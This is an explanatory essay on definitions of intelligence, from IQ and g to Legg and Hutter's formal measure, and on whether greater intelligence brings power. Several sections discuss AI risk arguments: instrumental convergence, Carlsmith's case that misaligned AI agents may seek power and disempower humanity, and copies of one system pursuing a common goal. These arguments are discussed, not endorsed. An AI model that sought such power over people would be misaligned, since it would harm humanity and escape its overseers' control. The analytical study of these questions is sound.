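# How intelligence is defined, and whether the capacity to dominate is part of it

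## What is the dispute about intelligence and power?

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Power is how much someone can bring about with the resources, authority and allies they have. Many warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a system far more intelligent than people would therefore be more powerful than people, but this is disputed. The dispute is partly about how to define intelligence, since some definitions measure the intelligence of an agent (anything that perceives its surroundings and acts in pursuit of goals) by how well it achieves its goals, which already resembles power.

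The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay of 16 May 2026, that someone asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that the world's most powerful rulers must then be its most intelligent people. Patel conceded that on such a definition "Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived." Yet people who imagine a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, do not usually picture a far more capable politician.

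### Patel's argument

One response is to define intelligence more narrowly, as skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes in the mind. But then its link with power looks weak, because the people with the most of this skill, such as physicists, are not the most powerful. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract ability than with height, but the essay gives no data.

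Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you, rather than from intelligence. Games such as Go, or Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, mislead us about this because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Stalin's life fits Patel's account. He was an exile in Siberia in 1916 and ruled the Soviet Union in 1936. His mind can't have improved enough in twenty years to explain the difference, but he had gained a party, a police force and an army that carried out his orders.

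A defender of the broad definition can answer that Stalin used his mind to take control of the party in the first place. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* says the standard view among rationalists (the online community where much of the AI risk debate developed) is that charisma happens in the brain and is therefore part of intelligence, and the essay mostly agrees. So the two sides can agree on how Stalin rose to power and still disagree about which parts of his rise to credit to intelligence.

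AI developers currently make their systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel sees no strong correlation between getting better at those tasks and gaining power. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful ruler has. But Patel thinks it is a mistake to conflate an AI that seeks power with one that is superhuman at science and technology.

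Finally, Patel considers groups, citing the economist Garett Jones for the finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while national IQ is strongly correlated with how well nations do, because clever people also make their neighbours more productive. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel concludes that we should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and should worry less about a single AI outthinking everyone.

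This conclusion is not especially comforting, and it builds on a point Patel had made earlier. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel argues that the main advantages of AIs have nothing to do with raw IQ and come from being digital, which allows people to copy, merge and scale them. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum used the same point to argue that thousands of near-identical copies of one very capable system could pursue a common goal without slowly winning allies, as a human ruler must. If so, "one AI outthinking everyone" and "an automated firm outcompeting everyone" may describe much the same event. The reply weakens the contrast Patel draws for AI, but not Patel's account of human rulers.

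### Domination without interference

Domination here means power over others that they cannot check or contest, following the political philosopher Philip Pettit. It is narrower than power in general, since an engineer who can build a bridge has a kind of power without dominating anyone.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, holds that one person dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first can interfere in it more or less at will, "with little or no difficulty or danger". Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the other person about it. Someone who can interfere in this way dominates the other person even if they never do it. Pettit's image is a row of open doors with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them. You may walk through whichever you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. The classic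 case is a slave whose kindly master leaves them undisturbed but could interfere at any time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a variation on that case that bears on intelligence. A slave comes to understand his master's psychology better and better, stays on his good side, and so suffers less interference. This insight makes the slave's life easier, but he is still just as subject to the master, because the law still lets the master do as he pleases.

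Not everyone accepts that a person can dominate others through power they never use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* reports Marilyn Friedman's objection that physically strong people could always overpower weaker ones, and persuasive people could always talk the gullible out of their savings, so domination as Pettit defines it could turn out to be everywhere. Ian Shapiro's counterexample is a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only black children. On Pettit's account, he seems to dominate the white children just as much. The most promising reply to Friedman counts only what someone could do without risking punishment, so a strong man in a country with working courts would not dominate weaker people just by being strong. Shapiro's case is harder to answer this way, because the bully could presumably attack any smaller child without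 being punished.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's account to a superintelligence given authority over people, and finds that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate them if they had no effective means of contesting its decisions. Rost adds that contesting a decision requires being able to tell when an interference is arbitrary, which people may be unable to do if they cannot follow the system's reasoning.

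### Being able to and wanting to

Intentions matter a great deal, however, to whether anyone gets hurt. Here the useful distinction is between capacity, what an agent could do if it tried, and propensity, what it tends to do, including whether it seeks power at all. (AI researchers usually say "capability" for the former.)

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction between capacities and propensities mathematically. The standard model of test performance puts the chance of success on an item at σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance rises around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability always raises the chance of success. For propensities, the researchers multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling,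 and rescale the result, so that success is likely only when the propensity is between a lower and an upper limit. For example, an agent might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15, but a reckless agent will go for the $500 and a timid one for the $10, even if both can do the arithmetic. In tests on six families of language models, capacities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did separately.

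None of the four propensities in those tests was a wish for power. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since released scoring guides and test items for 28 propensities, including "need for power", the tendency to seek personal impact or control. The work is at an early stage, and the reported check evaluates the test items, not how much any AI system seeks power. When a language model rated the items, it recovered the intended range exactly for 30.5% of them and to within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

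The best-known statements that intelligence brings no wish to dominate come from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist of Meta's research group. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that intelligence finds the means to a goal, but the goal has to come from elsewhere. In humans it came from natural selection, which is competitive, so our reasoning comes bundled with urges to beat rivals and pile up resources. On this view, a despot like Stalin is evidence about humans rather than about intelligence in general. Pinker adds in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that a designed system could just as easily be altruistic.

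LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make the same argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), saying that intelligence does not generate a drive for domination any more than horns do. They cite female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. LeCun has since made the claim more strongly, saying in a post quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'* that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". Business Insider reports that he gave Albert Einstein as an example.

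Some of Pinker's supporting claims are out of date. The 2018 piece says that Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks), but Rost notes that the heads of the major laboratories now project superintelligence within years. The point about motivation does not depend on those forecasts, and it seems right as far as it goes, because the ability to solve problems does not imply a desire to rule. LeCun goes further and says that people will design AI to be like a brilliant staff member with no wish to dominate, which is a prediction about engineering and needs its own evidence.

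The usual reply is that an AI might seek power because it is useful, even if the AI does not want power for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such aims instrumentally convergent, meaning that agents with very different final goals would find them useful and so would be likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this joins two claims that need separate support: that power would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will pursue it. The second does not follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once. Money would serve many of Thorstad's purposes, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it even if sure of getting away with it. A catastrophe also requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad shows that the step from power being useful to agents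 pursuing it that far needs an argument. That does not make the step false, since an AI may lack the scruples that would stop a person.

### The risk argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument that worries people is short:

1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
2. More intelligence brings more power.
3. So AI systems will be able to overpower people.

Versions of this argument are common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, found a version in six chains of argument from four speakers. They argued that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, so people could not control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the second step only briefly, saying that superintelligent systems may decide to end human existence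 and, "given their superior intelligence", will have the power to do so. It also says that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume, without much discussion, that intelligence is a single quantity by which all agents can be ranked.

The conclusion is only about capacity. To show that disaster will follow, the argument also needs a premise about propensity, and Pinker and LeCun object to that premise. Fuller versions of the argument include one. In the version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad sets out, Carlsmith claims that it will become feasible to build powerful AI agents and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also claims that agents with the goals we intend will be much harder to build than agents that lack those goals but are superficially attractive, and that some of the agents lacking those goals will seek power over people. He concludes that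 this will scale to the disempowerment of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Patel's objection is to the second step, and it shows that the argument risks using "intelligence" in two senses. The argument works only if both steps are true under the same definition. If "intelligence" means success at achieving goals across many domains, the second step is close to true by definition. But high scores in coding and mathematics then no longer establish the first step, because Stalin would rank above any physicist on this measure and nobody has shown that AI systems are on course to surpass him. If "intelligence" means abstract problem-solving, progress in coding and mathematics supports the first step directly, but the second becomes a factual claim that the physicists seem to count against.

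### Three questions to keep apart

How to define "intelligence" is partly a matter of choice. Some definitions are more useful than others or fit ordinary usage better, but adopting one does not change what any machine can do. If a definition implies that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and that seems absurd, this is a reason to revise the definition but not to think machines are less dangerous.

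Whether intelligence causes power is a question of fact, but casual observation is a poor way to answer it. Patel takes the absence of physicists from high office as a sign that abstract ability does little to bring power. LeCun takes Einstein as a sign that clever people do not want to dominate. If physicists mostly don't want to rule, their absence from high office is weak evidence of what would happen if they tried. A fair test would compare people who wanted power about equally and started from similar positions.

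Stalin's career shows that a man can gain enormous power without being a great scientist. It is harder to say how much of that power he owed to his own cunning, because we can't compare him with a less cunning man in the same post. He also had to work through other people at every stage and could not make copies of himself. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* distinguishes what makes an individual powerful in a world that already has markets and governments from what made the human species powerful to begin with. People who reason from Stalin to AI are using the first kind of case, and people who reason from humans and other animals are using the second, so they can reach opposite conclusions even if both have the history right.

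## How do psychologists define intelligence, and are there several kinds?

Most psychologists who study intelligence use a definition closer to Patel's narrow one than to the broad one about achieving goals. The best-known statement of their view is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), which came out of a public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ and class in America that also made claims about race. It defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience.

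Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign the statement. Of the 100 who replied in time, 52 signed and 48 declined. Only seven of those who declined said the statement did not represent the mainstream. Four disputed the idea of general intelligence. Much of the statement concerns average differences between racial groups, a far more contentious subject than the definition of intelligence.

The definition does not mention other people. The statement adds that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, and are not meant to. Such traits are sometimes essential for doing a job well, but Gottfredson holds that they carry over less from one task to another than general intelligence does. On this view, charm can help a politician without being part of intelligence.

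### How psychologists find g

Early in the twentieth century, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and populations. Scores on different mental tests almost always correlate positively, a pattern researchers call the positive manifold.

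Suppose a thousand people take four tests, and we measure how closely the scores on each pair of tests are related, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). The numbers below are invented.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
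| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman pioneered factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that would reproduce such a table. Here one variable, called g, is enough. Vocabulary has a "loading" of 0.8 on g, arithmetic 0.7, mental rotation 0.6 and digit memory 0.5. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for digit memory and about 44% on average across the four.

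Real tables are less tidy than this, but the 44% is realistic. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* puts the figure at about half for human IQ tests, which typically combine 11 to 17 measures. *Person-Centered Study of Cognitive Ability Dimensions Using Latent Profile Analysis* cites a range of 41% to 64%.

The cause of the correlations is a separate question. Spearman guessed that people differ in a kind of mental energy. In *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, McGrew, Schneider and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers often confuse g as a statistical summary with g as a mechanism in the brain. The correlations are observed, while a single underlying ability is only one possible explanation for them. Different abilities may instead help each other develop, or different tests may draw on some of the same mental processes.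 In either case, g would be like a car's horsepower, which summarizes how well the fuel, ignition and cooling systems work together but is not a part of the engine.

McGrew and colleagues also analysed the scores of people aged 9 to 19 without assuming g. The tests still fell into the familiar groups, and working memory and control of attention seemed to be central to the network. If the horsepower account is right, abilities correlate in people because of how human minds develop, and they would not necessarily correlate in a mind built another way.

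### Broad and narrow abilities

Some tests correlate with each other more strongly than their loadings on g would predict. Vocabulary and reading tests usually do, for example, because both depend on knowledge of language. Psychologists sorted tests into such clusters and arrived at the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, now the standard classification of mental abilities. Some AI researchers have borrowed it for their own tests.

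*General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes the hierarchy's three levels. The top level is g. The middle level consists of about eight broad abilities: acquired knowledge, reasoning about new problems (usually called fluid reasoning), working memory, learning efficiency, fluency of recall, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The bottom level consists of more than 80 narrow abilities, such as knowledge of words or memory for associations.

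John Horn and John Carroll agreed less than the joint name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test developer Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and compares the result to an arranged marriage. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction that matched no real ability. Carroll thought it might well reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact".

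Social skill barely features in the hierarchy. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists "knowledge of behavioral content", roughly the ability to read other people's behaviour, among the narrow abilities, and classes it as specialised knowledge alongside lip-reading and geography. McGrew reports proposals to add a broad emotional ability and to bring social and collaborative abilities into the framework, but nobody seems to have proposed adding power over others.

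### IQ is a ranking

An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people of about the same age. Test publishers set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. According to Gottfredson's statement, about 3% of Americans score above 130 and about the same share score below 70.

The IQ scale has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Equal gaps in IQ also don't necessarily reflect equal gaps in ability, just as the finishing order of a race shows who was faster but not by how much.

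The average also stays at 100 when everyone improves, because publishers periodically recalibrate their tests. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations among the tests weakened, so people can get better at the tests without a matching rise in g. But the correlations may not always weaken. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found gains on 11 of 12 subtests among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers between 1992 and 2016, with no weakening of the correlations, though the armed forces had selected these people for high ability.

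This makes IQ less useful in arguments about superintelligence. If scores follow the bell curve exactly, the top-ranked person out of eight billion has an IQ of about 195, so an IQ of 1,000 would not correspond to any position among humans. A machine can outscore everyone on a particular test, but IQ can't measure how far ahead it is, let alone how much more it could get done.

### Is intelligence like strength?

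The blogger Scott Alexander defends intelligence as a single, loose concept by comparing it with physical strength in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, in that he could lift more, grip harder and beat her at boxing or wrestling. People can say this without believing in a mysterious essence of strength. There may be no clear answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at different things, but the word is still useful because people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others.

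Alexander argues that mental abilities correlate about as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands. The grip strengths correlate at 0.76, and scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72.

Both pairs make the concept look somewhat stronger than it is. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, points out that both parts of the SAT rely on language, and the two hands are about as similar as two muscle groups can be. Alexander gives an example of a looser connection. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high but probably lower than the scores of some professors at a local university.

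The comparison still supports claims about large differences, such as that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler. Alexander also uses it to say that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees. But his examples of strength include beating someone in a fight, while his examples of intelligence are arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how to build things, none of which involves an opponent. So even if intelligence is as real as strength, that doesn't settle whether being better at these things helps you beat other people.

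### Gardner's multiple intelligences

In 1983, the psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the idea that intelligence is a single capacity. *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006) lists eight relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, naturalistic (recognising kinds of natural things), interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Each is a potential to process information, which people can use to solve problems or make products that their culture values.

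In *Beyond g*, the psychologist Beth Visser tested the theory by giving 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences, plus a measure of general ability. If the intelligences were independent, scores on the tests of one should have correlated only weakly with scores on the tests of another. Instead the scores mostly correlated, and factor analysis found a large g. All the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability. The musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not.

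Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, recounts the exchange that followed. Gardner objected that Visser's tests all drew on linguistic and logical ability. Visser and her colleagues answered that correlations depend on which people do well on which tests, whether or not the questions use words. They asked Gardner to supply better tests, which he has never done. A later study gave 294 children tasks based on Gardner's theory and found that their scores formed one factor, separate from the factor for conventional tests. This is some evidence that such tasks measure something IQ tests miss, but it is also evidence against several independent intelligences.

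Gardner once accepted that significant correlations between the intelligences would undermine his claim that they are independent. Gardner and Moran later suggested that correlations could reflect how the intelligences interact, which makes it hard to see what result would count against the theory. The list is still a reasonable description of things people can be good at, but the evidence that these abilities are independent is weak, except perhaps for music and movement.

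Gardner thinks politicians tend to have a "searchlight" profile, in which several intelligences are about equally strong and the person switches easily between them. Scientists and artists more often have a "laserlike" profile, in which one or two intelligences are stronger than the rest. Gardner does not describe politicians as exceptional in interpersonal intelligence, the ability to understand and deal with other people, though it sounds like the most useful intelligence for a ruler. If he is right about the profiles, we shouldn't expect the best physicists to make good politicians. But the theory describes potentials, so someone could have a politician's profile without ever holding office.

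### Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence has a better claim to be a distinct ability, partly because its leading researchers do not say that it is independent of g. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how well people reason about emotions. Questions on the MSCEIT 2 have right and wrong answers and cover four areas: recognising emotions, relating them to sensations and tasks, understanding how they change, and managing them in oneself and others. In a sample of 3,000 people, the results supported treating emotional intelligence as another broad ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy.

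Estimates of how closely emotional intelligence is related to g vary. Mayer and colleagues expect it to correlate at about 0.60 with other broad abilities, after correcting for measurement error. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of only 0.25 with cognitive ability, from an analysis that pooled many studies. Neither figure is close to 1, so emotional intelligence tests seem to measure something that a standard IQ test largely misses.

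The test may partly measure agreement with other people. On the original version, if 81% of a panel of experts chose an answer, anyone else who chose it scored 0.81. Critics of scoring by general consensus had worried that it would miss people with unusually good insight. For the new version, eight psychologists consulted the research and discussed their answers, and the developers dropped questions on which they could not agree. This is an improvement, but a high score still can't show that someone understands people better than the experts do, so the test would be a poor way to detect superhuman social skill.

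Managing other people's emotions is closer to exercising power than anything in a standard IQ test. The original theory described this ability as regulating emotions for the well-being of oneself and others. In the new questions, test-takers read about a situation and choose the response that would achieve a particular emotional outcome. A nurse calming a patient and an interrogator frightening a prisoner could both use that skill. Zadorozhny and colleagues note that Machiavellian people (cynical manipulators) tend to have more empathy than others and use it to exploit people. Social insight can therefore help someone dominate, but a high score does not show that they would want to or that they have power over anyone.

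### Sternberg's successful intelligence

Robert Sternberg's theory comes closest to Patel's broad definition. He distinguishes analytical intelligence (evaluating and comparing ideas), creative intelligence (producing new ones) and practical intelligence (making ideas work in everyday life). *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes an interview in which he defines "successful intelligence" as skill at achieving "whatever it is you want to attain", given the society and culture you live in.

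The main test of the theory was the Rainbow Project. Sternberg and his collaborators gave about 1,000 American students tests of all three abilities and reported the results in 2006. High school grades and SAT scores accounted for about 16% of the variation in college grades, and adding the new tests raised this to about 25%. This gain is useful but is weak evidence for three separate intelligences. The multiple-choice questions for all three abilities fell on a single factor, so the format of a question seemed to matter more than the ability it was supposed to measure. The psychologist Nathan Brody had already reanalysed data from an earlier version of Sternberg's test and argued that all three scores were related to g.

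Creativity is probably the most separate of the three. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite an average correlation of only 0.17 between creativity and cognitive ability, though the figure varies a lot with how researchers define each.

Sternberg also holds that intelligent people may adapt to their environment, shape it to suit themselves, or leave it for a better one. An Encyclopaedia Britannica definition that Legg and Hutter list mentions the same three options. Since a person's environment includes other people, shaping it can include controlling them. For example, a party official can shape his environment by filling committees with loyal supporters.

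Even so, Sternberg's definition measures success against each person's own aims, not by how much power they have. His examples include becoming a good basketball player or actress. An actress who gets the career she wanted could be as successfully intelligent as a dictator. If Stalin wanted power, his rise counts in his favour under this definition, but it doesn't make him the most intelligent person who ever lived.

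### Stanovich's separation of rationality

Unlike Gardner and Sternberg, Keith Stanovich keeps the word "intelligence" for roughly what IQ tests measure. He argues that these tests leave out rationality, by which he means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that best achieve your goals. This distinction would explain why clever people fall for frauds or hold foolish beliefs.

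Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak published a long test of rational thinking in 2016. Total scores correlated at about 0.7 with cognitive ability, nearly as high as the correlation between the two parts of the SAT. A critic can fairly say that the test mostly measures g. Stanovich can answer that a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and that some failures of reasoning have little to do with intelligence. His research with West and Toplak found, for example, that intelligent people were about as prone as others to judge evidence by whether it favoured their own side.

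Stanovich's distinction helps with Patel's problem. Part of what the broad definition calls intelligence is what Stanovich calls rationality. But even perfect rationality means doing the best you can with the resources you have, so a person with few resources may still achieve very little. For example, the slave who learns to handle his master is behaving rationally but remains enslaved.

### Intelligence as a title to rule

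None of these theories includes power over others in its definition of intelligence. But people have often connected the two, usually to justify power that someone already had or wanted. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces this habit to ancient Greece. Plato wanted philosophers to rule. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature because they lack reason, and that men should rule women on similar grounds. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans instead justified authority by piety, birth or divine right. From the seventeenth century, they revived Aristotle's argument to defend colonial conquest.

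The scientific study of intelligence developed alongside such ideas. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. Sabers en acció's *Psychology, human difference, and the controversial history of intelligence science* describes it as a statistical study of 1,000 eminent British men, including statesmen, judges and military commanders. Galton treated their eminence as a sign of mental ability, much as Patel's questioner did with the world's most powerful rulers. But if we assume that powerful people are intelligent, we can't use them as evidence that intelligence brings power.

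In 1905, Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test, to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a tool for ranking people. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits, and Carl Brigham used the results to rank supposed races by intelligence. Brigham later admitted that this analysis was baseless, but by then his work had helped bring about harsher immigration laws.

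This history is a good reason to be suspicious when powerful people claim to be more intelligent than those they rule. It does not show that g is an illusion, and Cave says he takes no position on the science. It also does not show that intelligence has no effect on power. Aristotle claimed that superior reason gives someone a right to rule, whereas the argument about AI is only that superior intelligence would make a machine able to overpower people.

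Cave also suggests this history helps explain the fear of superintelligence. People who grew up with the idea that the clever should rule the less clever will naturally expect clever machines to enslave them. Affluent white men, whose position has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, have the most to lose and so may worry the most. This may well explain part of the fear, but we can't conclude from it whether such machines could take control.

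## How is intelligence defined formally for machines?

IQ scores rank people against other people, so AI researchers who wanted to compare machines needed a different kind of definition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, defines intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world."

Achieving a goal usually takes muscle, money or other people's help as well as thought, and McCarthy seems to count only the thought as intelligence. On this reading, Stalin's skill at working out whom to promote was part of his intelligence, but the army that obeyed him was not. McCarthy does not say exactly where the computational part ends. He concedes that researchers cannot yet characterise in general which computational procedures they want to call intelligent.

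In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to turn this kind of definition into an equation. They looked for what ten definitions by psychologists, including Sternberg's, had in common. They settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is almost exactly what Patel told his questioner.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

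In their framework, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the environment might toss two coins each round and reward the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

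The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter use rewards because we can't explain a goal in words to every machine, just as we can't explain one to a dog, but we can reward the behaviour we want.

The measure has three ingredients:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V is between 0 and 1.
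- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a short program, because a simple loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly does not.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so simple environments count for more.

To get the agent's intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), we multiply its expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results:

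Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Legg and Hutter offer the sum as a definition and suggest that, in practice, one could approximate it by testing an agent in a large sample of environments.

Legg and Hutter can still rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays chess superbly but gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past does better. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and every way the future might go, which no real computer could do. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a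 human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

### Resources, luck and effort

In this framework, an agent is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. Its money, weapons and followers are part of the environment, so to compare two agents we have to imagine both in the same environments. To compare Stalin with a physicist, we would ask how each would have done as an exile in Siberia in 1916, in the physicist's laboratory, and in every other environment. Stalin's army would not raise his score, and his career would be evidence of how he does in only one environment. The formal definition therefore doesn't imply that the most powerful person is the most intelligent, although the informal version seemed to.

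Success in a single environment can also be luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which someone points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds, an intelligent player will say yes every time. But unknown to the players, anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round gets shot. A player too dim to have spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what you know, whether or not they do succeed. A ruler who gained power through a series of reckless gambles may therefore have been lucky rather than intelligent.

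However, the measure does not separate capacity from propensity. An agent that could collect the reward but doesn't try gets the same score as one that can't. Legg and Hutter accept this, arguing that intelligence an agent never applied to a goal would be unobservable and make no practical difference. But a low score would be a misleading guide to what an agent could do if it started trying.

### A game of conquest

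To see how much skill at conquest contributes to the total, suppose there are only three environments: two ordinary tasks and a game of conquest with a somewhat longer program. Agent A is good at the ordinary tasks but very bad at conquest, while Agent B is mediocre at the ordinary tasks but always wins the game.

| Environment | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's total | Added to B's total |
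|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task (K = 2) | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Second task (K = 3) | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| Conquest (K = 5) | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A scores higher on intelligence, although B would defeat A in any war. B's perfect record at conquest adds only 0.03 to its score.

But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose we switch to a machine on which the conquest game has a one-bit program and the other two programs stay the same length. The weight of conquest rises from 1/32 to 1/2. A now scores about 0.38 and B about 0.69, although neither agent has changed. B scores higher than A whenever the conquest program is two bits or shorter.

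A realistic game of conquest would need a program far longer than five bits, so the game's weight would be tiny. The same is true of realistic versions of cooking or engineering. Success at conquest would therefore add very little directly to an agent's score, but the skills behind it, such as planning ahead, could also earn rewards in many simpler environments.

### Does the choice of machine make much difference?

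Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal computer can run programs written for another with a translation program, so switching machines lengthens a program by at most the length of the translation. That added length is small for a program of a million bits, but each bit halves the weight, so a difference of four bits changes the weight sixteenfold, as it did for conquest. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

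Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unrestricted choice of reference machine can change an agent's intelligence score by as much as the scale allows. AIXI is supposedly the most intelligent agent possible. Once we know its first action, we can choose a reference machine that puts 99% of the weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

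A similar trick can make almost any behaviour that a computer could follow score as highly intelligent. For doing nothing, we can choose a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then stops all rewards forever. With a suitable choice, doing nothing comes as close as we like to the highest possible score. We could do the same for attacking everyone or always surrendering.

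Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective". This is a concession from Hutter, since the 2007 paper listed objectivity among the measure's advantages. A defender can reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter also call them unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for which machines are natural. We could require that a machine's programs translate easily into those of some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

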